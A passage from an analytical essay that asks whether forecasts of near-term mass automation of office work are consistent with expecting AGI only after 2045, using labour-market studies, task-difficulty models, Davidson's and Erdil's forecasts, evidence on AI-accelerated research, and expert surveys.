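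Many firms may also be using AI without replacing anyone. The computer scientist Cal Newport interviewed several small-business owners who relied on it heavily, and they mostly used it to write rough programs that simplified parts of their operations. We can't infer from a handful of interviews how large companies are using it.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known sign of displacement is among young workers. Using US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that after generative AI spread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to a comparison group. They found little effect on older workers or in less exposed fields. Because the fall is relative, it does not mean that 13 per cent of the young workers' jobs disappeared. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10 per cent, the young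 workers' employment would have fallen by only about 4 per cent.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites this result alongside several that complicate it. Wages in the exposed roles rose as employment fell, which suggests that firms were keeping fewer, more experienced people rather than replacing everyone with AI. Davis (2026) similarly found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable.

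The most direct challenge comes from Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark and checked whether it was linked to individual firms' use of generative AI. If AI was taking these jobs, the decline should have been steeper at firms that had adopted it, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no strong link. Something else, such as weaker demand for what these firms sell, may therefore have caused the decline in Denmark and perhaps part of the American one.

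The Danish result is weaker evidence against the idea that employers are acting on sales claims. A firm that stops hiring graduates because it expects AI to do their work next year has displaced them without adopting AI, and comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss this. But the data would look the same if AI had nothing to do with the decline, so they don't support the idea either. A better test would compare firms by what their managers expected of AI when they stopped hiring.

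More companies are blaming AI for layoffs. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* reported in October 2026 that US companies had cited AI more often than any other reason for layoffs that year. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

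Companies' explanations for their layoffs are also unreliable. A commenter on Newport's blog points out that an executive whose company is in trouble will find it easier to tell investors that AI is replacing the staff than to admit to a crisis. On the other hand, the count leaves out people whom firms never hired, and they may well outnumber those laid off if the damage is mostly to young workers.

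With unemployment at 4.0 per cent, AI plainly hasn't caused mass displacement yet. The figures are compatible with harm to people starting their careers, but they don't show whether AI is replacing those people because it does the work well, because it does it cheaply, or because their employers have misjudged it.

### How many job losses bad AI could cause

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), suggests a way to distinguish these explanations if the losses grow. In its model, workers lose their jobs because AI becomes able to do cognitive work. In the mildest scenario, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the most extreme, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but by then AI is doing almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy is growing by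 15 per cent a year. So if AI displaces people because it can do their jobs well, unemployment on that scale should come with very fast growth. High unemployment with ordinary growth would look more like so-so automation, unless a normal recession had caused it.

Suppose the forecaster who is 90 per cent sure that there will be no AGI before 2045 is also 80 per cent sure that there will be heavy job losses by 2031, whether or not the work is automated. As before, the probability that both forecasts come true must be at least 70 per cent. Dividing by 90 per cent shows that the forecaster has to consider the job losses at least 78 per cent likely even if AGI doesn't arrive before 2045.

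It is easy to believe both that AGI is far away and that job losses will soon be heavy if "heavy" means that 5% of office workers lose their jobs, since cheap chatbots and managers who overrate them can exist without AGI. It is much harder to believe if "heavy" means most office workers. A bank can frustrate callers with a poor chatbot for years, but a law firm that replaced most of its lawyers and paralegals with inferior software would miss deadlines and lose cases, and its clients would move to a firm that had kept its staff. The more work employers give to machines that do it badly, the more they would gain by rehiring people.

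This view can support a forecast that AI will put a sizeable minority of workers out of work while AGI is still far away. It can't support the claim that machines will soon do most work about as well as people, because it assumes the machines aren't good enough. Someone who predicts that AI will do most office work by 2031, then defends the prediction by pointing to firms that cut staff too soon, has switched to a different and weaker forecast.

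## How quickly partial automation would lead to AGI

Suppose machines can do most office work by 2031. Some people would expect them to be able to do the rest within a year or two, while others think the last tenth could take decades. Anyone confident both that AI will soon automate most work and that AGI is far away needs the slower forecast to be right, because partial automation would have to last until at least the mid-2040s.

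Automation here means feasible automation. AGI means AI that can perform every task people can, the definition used by economists who model the gap between partial automation and AGI. This strict definition favours the view that AGI is far away, since one task that AI can't do is enough to delay it.

### How the hardest tasks set the gap

Imagine a line of all the tasks people do for pay, from easiest to hardest for a machine. AI's *reach* is the difficulty of the hardest task it can do. Suppose AI can now do half the tasks and its reach doubles every year.

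If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty from zero to some maximum, AI that can do half of them is halfway to the maximum. If the difficulty it can handle doubles every year, it will be able to do the other half a year later. Progress would have looked slow until shortly before it was complete, since two years before AI could do half the tasks, it could do only an eighth of them.

The gap is much longer if some tasks are far harder than the rest. Suppose the share of tasks left falls with the square root of AI's reach, so that reach has to quadruple to halve what is left. After *t* years the share left is

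0.5 × 2^(−*t*/2).

AI can then do 90 per cent of tasks after about 4.6 years and 99 per cent after about 11.3, but it never reaches 100.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) builds a model of the economy on this idea. It measures a task's difficulty by the computing power a machine needs to perform it. Adding numbers in a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, even though people find it effortless.

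Korinek and Suh define tasks much more narrowly than a job description does. Teaching economics, for example, breaks down into recalling theories, preparing slides, reading the expressions on students' faces and many other things. New jobs mostly recombine small tasks that already existed. Writing prompts for AI models was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result. If Korinek and Suh are right about this, people can stay ahead of machines by moving into new occupations only if the new work includes something that machines still can't do.

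In their baseline AGI scenario, tasks have a maximum difficulty, and each doubling of AI's reach adds the same share of tasks. Machines can do about 61 per cent of tasks at the start and all of them 20 years later, a gain of about two percentage points a year. A more aggressive version takes five years. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, task difficulty has no maximum and AGI never arrives. The share of tasks left to people shrinks by only 1 per cent a year, so after 69 years people still have half of the tasks they have now.

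| How difficulty varies, if AI can now do half of tasks and its reach doubles yearly | Years to 90% | Years to 99% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly up to a maximum | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Same share of tasks in each doubling (if the first half took ten years) | 8 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Share left falls with the square root of reach | 4.6 | 11.3 | Never |

Korinek and Suh's remaining scenario, a "bout of automation", comes closest to fitting both beliefs. AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, perhaps most cognitive work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains, so rapid automation can stop well short of AGI. In their simulation, wages collapse at first because too many people compete for the remaining work. After about nine years, the economy has accumulated enough capital for labour to become scarce again, and wages start to rise.

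However, Korinek and Suh assume the long tail without offering evidence for it. They suggest that laws or customs might reserve some tasks for people, such as the work of judges and priests. That kind of tail would protect jobs without delaying AGI in the usual sense, because a machine that could decide cases as well as any judge would have that ability even if the law barred it from doing so. The claim that AGI is far away depends on a long tail of tasks that machines are unable to do.

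The difficulty of human tasks arguably must have a maximum, because a human brain has finite computing capacity and so can't do anything infinitely hard to compute. This rules out an endless tail of ever harder tasks, but the maximum could still be very high.

Our forecaster expects AI to automate most office work by 2031 but expects no AGI before 2045. Suppose AI can do half of office tasks in 2031, and that AGI means being able to do 99 per cent of them. If AI's reach doubles every year, it will stay below 99 per cent until 2045 only if each doubling removes no more than 24 per cent of the tasks still left. If reach doubles every six months, the limit is 13 per cent. The forecast therefore requires a thick tail, where each doubling removes only a small share of the remaining tasks, or slow doublings, or some of both.

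### Testing models on thousands of job tasks

Nobody has measured the difficulty of all human work, but *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue. People with experience of each kind of work gave more than 60,000 ratings of whether a manager would accept the results without edits. The models' work was at least barely good enough in 60 per cent of cases, at least as good as an average worker's in 50 per cent, and better in 27 per cent.

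Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. At a success rate of 60 per cent, making a task ten times as long lowered the rate by about 6.6 percentage points. In METR's earlier tests on software and research tasks, success fell about four times as steeply with length, so the same change would have lowered the rate from 60 to about 34 per cent.

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a "crashing wave", because a modest improvement can suddenly take AI from failing most tasks of a certain length to completing most of them. They call the flatter pattern a "rising tide". Newer models improved quickly, and by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

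If this continues, models would produce acceptable work on most of these tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. By 2035, they would almost always produce work as good as an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues regard these projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

On this evidence, going from 70 per cent of text-based tasks to nearly all of them would take about ten years. That would be a long period of partial automation, but it would end in 2035 rather than in 2045.

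The test probably makes the tail look shorter than it is, though. The researchers included only tasks on which GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time. They put all the necessary information in the prompt and limited answers to 700 words. Someone who spends a week on a task usually spends much of it finding information, consulting colleagues and revising earlier work. Leaving out these steps may be why the week-long tasks were not much harder than the short ones. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate of the 22 job families, just under 50 per cent, even though the test excluded work such as a paralegal's phone calls.

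The study gives good evidence that AI is improving across a wide range of written work, but it doesn't show how many more years AI would need to do the work it excluded. If continual learning is the main missing ability, AI's success rate on the written tasks could approach 100 per cent while it still couldn't do whole occupations.

### Davidson's three years

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate 100 per cent. His median estimate was about three years. He gave roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than a year and a one in five chance that it would take more than ten.

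The model combines hardware and software into "effective compute". If developers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, their effective compute doubles even if they buy no new chips. Davidson guessed that full automation would need around 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20 per cent system. At one doubling a year, that increase would take just over 13 years. Achieving it in three years would require a doubling every 2.7 months.

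He expected this speed because partial automation helps to fund and carry out the rest. As AI becomes more valuable, companies spend more on chips and training, and AI does a growing share of the work of improving chips and software. In such a model, automating a lot of work makes progress towards AGI much faster, so a wait of decades between the two is unlikely.

Davidson's figures are now mainly of historical interest, since he chose many of them before language models were doing much paid work. It is also unclear whether AI has passed his 20 per cent mark. It did so long ago on the written tasks in the Mertens study, but "readily automate" also requires that firms could use the system profitably without much delay. Still, his model gives about a 20 per cent chance to a gap of more than ten years, and that gap starts from a much earlier point than the automation of *most* office work. Someone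 who is 87.5 per cent sure that a gap of 14 years will follow that later point disagrees sharply with the model.

More recent forecasters have concentrated on when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, models the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. An AI that is superhuman at research might still be unable to do some other jobs, so this is not quite a forecast of AGI. But if they are right, a very large number of AI systems will soon be working around the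 clock on the tasks that remain hardest to automate.

### Erdil's case for twenty years

In April 2025, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued for a much slower forecast in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). His median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years. Remote work here means any work people can do from home, which excludes most physical jobs. Automating all of it would come close to meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, though Erdil doesn't require a single system to do it all.

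Erdil pointed out that people who expect AGI soon are usually extrapolating some trend in how impressive AI seems, and nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do every remote job. He preferred to extrapolate AI revenue. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US national income, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 per cent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces around a quarter of the world's output, which suggests that such jobs pay $30 trillion a year worldwide. They make up a smaller share of work in other countries, so Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion and treated it as the annual revenue at which AI would have automated remote work.

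Erdil based the trend on the sales of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. If those sales kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would reach the threshold in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast. In his preferred forecast, Nvidia's growth rate fell by around 30 per cent with each doubling of revenue.

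Erdil's other main argument was about computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated that they were only a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that involve many steps. This is a form of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. He inferred that the last tasks to be automated would need a lot of computation, and that AI would initially need at least as much as the brains of the people it replaced.

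If a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^24. Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, roughly 2,000 times fewer. If the stock of chips doubled every year, it would close that gap in 11 years, by the end of 2035. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the capacity of all human brains. That is far more than his argument requires, because most people don't do remote work.

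### Nvidia's revenue since then

Nvidia's results are an early test of the slowdown. Xinhua reported that its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it announced in November 2026, double the figure for a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $463 billion. Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion is about 43 times as much, so revenue that doubled every year would cross it in about 5.4 years (log₂ 43), in the spring of 2032.

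His original calculation pointed to 2032 or 2033. So in the first year and a half, growth has at least kept up with the trend he expected it to fall below. He had also noted that Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising by $20 billion a quarter since early 2023. Over the past year it rose nearly three times as fast.

The developers' revenue has grown even faster. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

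Growth could still slow. Suppose the next doubling of Nvidia's revenue takes a year and the growth rate then drops by 30 per cent with each doubling. The four doublings after that would take 1.4, 2.0, 2.9 and 4.2 years, and revenue would reach $20 trillion after about 14 years, around the end of 2040. Erdil's slowdown therefore puts the date almost nine years later than steady growth does, and one good year isn't enough to settle which is right.

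Revenue is also a weak proxy for what AI can do. Erdil's threshold assumes that employers would pay about as much for AI as they now pay in wages, but competition could drive the price far lower. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of today's wages, the threshold would be $2 trillion, which Nvidia's revenue would pass in about two years at its present pace. Nvidia's sales could also be well below the value of the work, because chips are only part of what AI costs and other companies make them too.

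Revenue can also overstate how much work AI has automated. Companies buy chips for the work they expect AI to do later. OpenAI's revenue is less than a tenth of Nvidia's, so much of the present spending is a bet that could go wrong, as the internet boom did. And some AI revenue will come from things nobody was ever paid to do, like making a cartoon for one child at bedtime. Revenue on this scale would be good evidence that AI had become enormously useful, but very poor evidence about whether it could do the last few per cent of jobs.

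Erdil's case is sometimes useful to people who think AGI is far away, but it gives little support to someone who also thinks AI will soon automate most work. He gave remote work about an even chance of being fully automated by 2045, and a 30 per cent chance within ten years. More importantly, he expected the automation itself to be slow, but he thought that once AI had automated much of the economy, growth in output, chips and data would feed on itself and speed everything up. If most office work were automated by 2031, his reasoning suggests that the rest would follow quickly.

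### The software-only singularity

AI might speed up its own development long before it automates the wider economy. In a *software-only singularity*, automated researchers improve AI software, which lets the same chips run more and better automated researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without much new hardware.

Whether this happens depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose doubling the efficiency of AI software takes a year of research today. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and any number of doublings would fit into four years. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and progress slows. Real software has physical limits, but a few years of the first pattern would transform AI.

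This arithmetic leaves out experiments. Erdil gave the singularity only about a 10 per cent chance within ten years, mainly because researchers need computing power and data as well as ideas. If researchers spend a third of their time waiting for experiments, making them infinitely fast at everything else would only triple the pace of progress. Erdil defined the singularity as a tenfold acceleration lasting at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. A tenfold acceleration would require researchers to spend less than a tenth of their time waiting.

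Better researchers could reduce the waiting by choosing their experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Erdil replied that many important advances in AI software work only at large scale, so small experiments wouldn't reveal them. He also thought that an AI researcher's job is as messy as other office jobs, and that AI would not automate it much earlier than the others.

He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He thought the singularity was about as likely as not if they failed, which implies that he gave them roughly a 20 per cent chance of failing.

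Even his sceptical estimate of 10 per cent is a serious problem for our forecaster, who gives at most a 10 per cent chance of AGI before 2045. If a software-only singularity would lead to AGI, that route alone accounts for the full 10 per cent, so the forecaster would have to give AGI no chance of arriving by a slower route before then.

Some recent evidence supports Erdil on the importance of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given performance 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If developers run out of good data and can't create more, automated researchers with good ideas about design might not achieve much.

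But Patel and Han mention a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that much of the work on data is trial and error. Researchers filter a dataset one way, train a model and see how it performs, and AI might automate this process quite easily. Patel and Han also warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that designs which made larger training runs possible were worth more than their 3.7-fold figure suggests.

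Forecasts of the singularity depend on uncertain measurements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that software improvements cut the computation needed for a given ability several-fold each year, but that changing some statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure was for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work.

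If Claude did 26 per cent of the research instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The remaining 74 per cent would limit the overall speed, just as the hardest tasks do in the wider economy. However, Claude presumably also helps people with the work it doesn't lead, so the effect could be larger.

METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that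 would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, so perhaps each company got a single boost from the same technique, and Anthropic got it later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026)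 partly fits this account, since it found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

A one-off boost should leave Anthropic progressing at a steady, higher speed. If Claude's research is the cause, progress should keep accelerating as Claude takes over more of the work. Another year of data would probably be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

OpenAI's figures raise a similar question. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the perplexity of the company's models after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of four predicts the next piece of text about as well as someone guessing among four equally likely options. OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out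 of their training.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This looks like the jump one would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research.

The recent speedup could also be OpenAI catching up after a setback. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once and use computing power that had been sitting idle. If so, the slow years and the fast months should be averaged together. The logarithm fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the following nine months. That averages just under 0.05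 a year over the whole four years, about a third of the recent pace.

There are doubts about the measure too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training greatly improved OpenAI's models in those years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan, adds that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. The OpenAI figures therefore add only a little to the case that AI is speeding up its own development.

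AI research also includes work that AI still does badly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a program, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

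This somewhat supports the doubts about automated AI research that Dwarkesh Patel held in December 2025 and dropped after AI's success in mathematics. The analogy with mathematics is imperfect because AI research, unlike a proof, can have to wait for a training run that costs millions of dollars, so the limits on computing power that Erdil describes still apply to it.

Even a modest speed-up would shorten the gap considerably. If AI research stays at twice its old pace, so that reach doubles every six months, then under the square-root tail AI would go from half of tasks to 99 per cent in 5.6 years instead of 11.3. Our forecaster would then need to assume a much thicker tail or have a strong reason to expect the speed-up to end.

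Partial automation might not lead quickly to AGI if companies deliberately slowed down. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports such shared measures and says the industry must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. If companies stopped at systems good enough for most office work, partial automation could last as long as the agreement held. But to delay AGI until 2045, the agreement would have to hold for about 14 years in every country able to build such systems, and participating companies would have to give up the profits from automating the remaining work.

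## What surveys show about people who forecast both

Few public figures explicitly make both claims, but researchers have asked thousands of less prominent people when they expect AGI and how much work machines will take over. Most of the questions were about what work machines could feasibly do, and the definitions of AGI varied considerably.

### A gap of about seventy years

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) exists once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury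 service. HLMI is a strict form of AGI, since it includes physical tasks and allows no exceptions.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the combined forecasts from all three surveys.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
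| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance by 2047 but didn't give full automation of labor (FAOL) an even chance until 2116. These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is a set of tasks, or perhaps one large task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The chance of FAOL by any given year therefore can't be lower than the chance of HLMI.

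AI Impacts chose at random which of the two questions each person answered, so the 69-year gap between the forecasts doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Random groups of that size should have much the same beliefs, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Averaging can't explain it either. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If everyone thought FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by every date, the averages would show the same order. So either the two groups understood the questions differently, or many researchers would contradict themselves if asked both questions.

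The later dates are very rough. Half of the respondents gave the chance of FAOL by set dates, the last 50 years away, so any date after 2073 for this group comes from the fitted curve. This may be one reason the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The gap also appears in the 10 per cent dates, which are much nearer, but it was only ten years there in 2023.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they find that wording matters a lot. People asked to name the year in which HLMI would become 50 per cent likely gave a combined answer of 17 years away. When other people gave the chance of HLMI by set years, their answers implied a wait of 34 years. The 17-year difference is large for such a small change in wording, but it is only a quarter of the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

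The HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL question did not. People answering about FAOL may therefore have allowed for wars and other disasters, but it's hard to believe that most of them expected one bad enough to delay automation by decades.

The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. Before giving a date for FAOL, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were jobs in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. Thinking about hard cases may have improved these forecasts, or it may only have made the obstacles more vivid.

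People may also have understood "task" narrowly, as a short, well-specified piece of work. A machine could then do every task and still be unable to do a whole job, which is close to Dwarkesh Patel's view of today's models. On this reading, FAOL matches AGI more closely than HLMI does, and the researchers' date for AGI would be 2116. Others may have thought that tasks were purely mental while occupations included physical work, although AI Impacts' examples of tasks included folding laundry and wiring a house. Some may instead have ignored the instruction about feasibility and given a date for when employers would actually hand every job over to machines.

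Taken at face value, the researchers' forecasts put a fully general machine first and the automation of all jobs decades later. Someone who thinks AGI is far away and mass automation is near expects the reverse. The narrow reading of "task" would put task automation before AGI, but even then it reaches a 50% chance only in 2047. The surveys therefore provide no evidence that AI researchers hold both beliefs. They are better evidence that forecasts about "all tasks" and "all jobs" can differ by decades when they should be nearly the same.

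### People who answered both questions

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) asked the same people about jobs and AGI. The respondents were 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing program. They judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, then gave dates by which a machine might match a typical person in most professions. Walsh called this HLMI, the same term AI Impacts used for a much higher standard.

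On average, the AI experts thought 31 of the 70 occupations were at risk by 2037, and the robotics experts thought 29 were. The AI experts gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, and the robotics experts by 2065. At first sight, both groups held something like both beliefs, since they thought over 40 per cent of the occupations were at risk within 20 years and AGI was more than 40 years away.

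The resemblance is weaker than it looks. An occupation can be "at risk" without being very likely to be automated, and 40 per cent isn't most. An expert could expect 44 per cent of occupations to be automated by 2037 and more than half by 2061 without contradiction. The readers' answers are also consistent. They put 36.5 of the 70 occupations (52 per cent) at risk by 2037 and gave an even chance that machines could do most professions by 2039. These percentages are weak evidence about the whole economy, though, because the 70 occupations were chosen for an earlier study because they could be classified with confidence.

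Walsh's most useful result is that people who expected HLMI later typically thought fewer occupations were at risk. If people who believe AGI is distant also commonly believed that automation will be rapid, we would expect no such pattern, or the opposite one. However, the result follows partly from his definition, because he defines HLMI by how many professions machines can do.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) report forecasts closer to the two beliefs. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked what share of the tasks people are paid to do could feasibly be automated. The median answer was 21.5 per cent at the time, 40 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten.

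They also asked how long it would take AI to do a given share of these tasks at least as well as a typical person. Some questions were about many systems working collectively and others about one broadly capable system, the distinction that Eric Drexler's picture of AI services depends on.

| Milestone (median answers, in years after 2018) | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
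| Many systems can do 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Many systems can do 90% | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| One system can do 90% | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Many systems can do 99% | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One system can do 99% | 30 | 50 | 100 |

A single system that can do 99 per cent of paid tasks is AGI by most definitions. The median answers were therefore that most tasks would be automated within ten years, by 2028, and that AGI would take half a century, until 2068. Of these surveys, this one is probably the best evidence that many experts have held a version of both beliefs.

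They were much more confident about one than the other. A 10 per cent chance of AGI within 30 years means being 90 per cent sure that it won't arrive before 2048, which is almost exactly what our forecaster thinks. But the median answer gave only an even chance that AI could do half of all tasks by 2028. Suppose one person gave both of these answers. The chance of AGI before 2048, if AI could do half of all tasks by 2028, would then be at most

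0.10 / 0.50 = 20 per cent.

The forecaster who is 80 per cent sure of near-term automation has to keep the equivalent figure below 12.5 per cent. The conference attendees' position is coherent and somewhat easier to defend, mainly because they were less sure about automation.

Their answers give little support to the idea that specialised systems will do most work long before a general one can. They expected a single system to reach 90 per cent of tasks only seven and a half years after a collection of systems, and their median dates for 99 per cent were the same. They expected the hardest tasks to take decades, whether one system did them or many.

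These answers are now mostly of historical interest. People who thought that AI could already do a fifth of all paid tasks in 2018, two years before GPT-3, must have used a loose definition of doing a task. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that individual estimates of the share covered almost the whole range from none to all, so there was a great deal of disagreement around the medians. People at the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, and were more confident in them, than people at the other two conferences.

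### The LEAP panel's forecasts for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the LEAP panel much more recently, in April and May 2026. It asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, strictly defined as a system that beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation. The median expert said 80 per cent. If it does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, also said 80 per cent but gave 2047 as the median year.

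Someone who gave all of the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI at 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 per cent, by 2039 and at 40 per cent by 2050. Interpolating gives roughly 30 per cent before 2045, so this person would be about 70 per cent sure that AGI won't arrive before then, whereas our forecaster is 90 per cent sure. A person can give a median date of 2050 and still think there is a substantial chance of AGI in the 2030s, so giving that date doesn't commit them to the distant-AGI claim.

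Such calculations can mislead, because medians from different questions may not describe any one person's views. Suppose three experts give 10, 20 and 40 per cent on one question and, in the same order, 60, 5 and 20 per cent on another. The median is 20 per cent both times, but no expert gave 20 per cent twice. The answer to this question also depends on the panel agreeing that AGI has arrived. If AGI arrived in 2041 and the panel argued about it until 2045, the right answer would be 2045.

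The panel's nearer-term forecasts are compatible with late AGI. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Such AI would be very useful, but it would fall far short of automating most office work.

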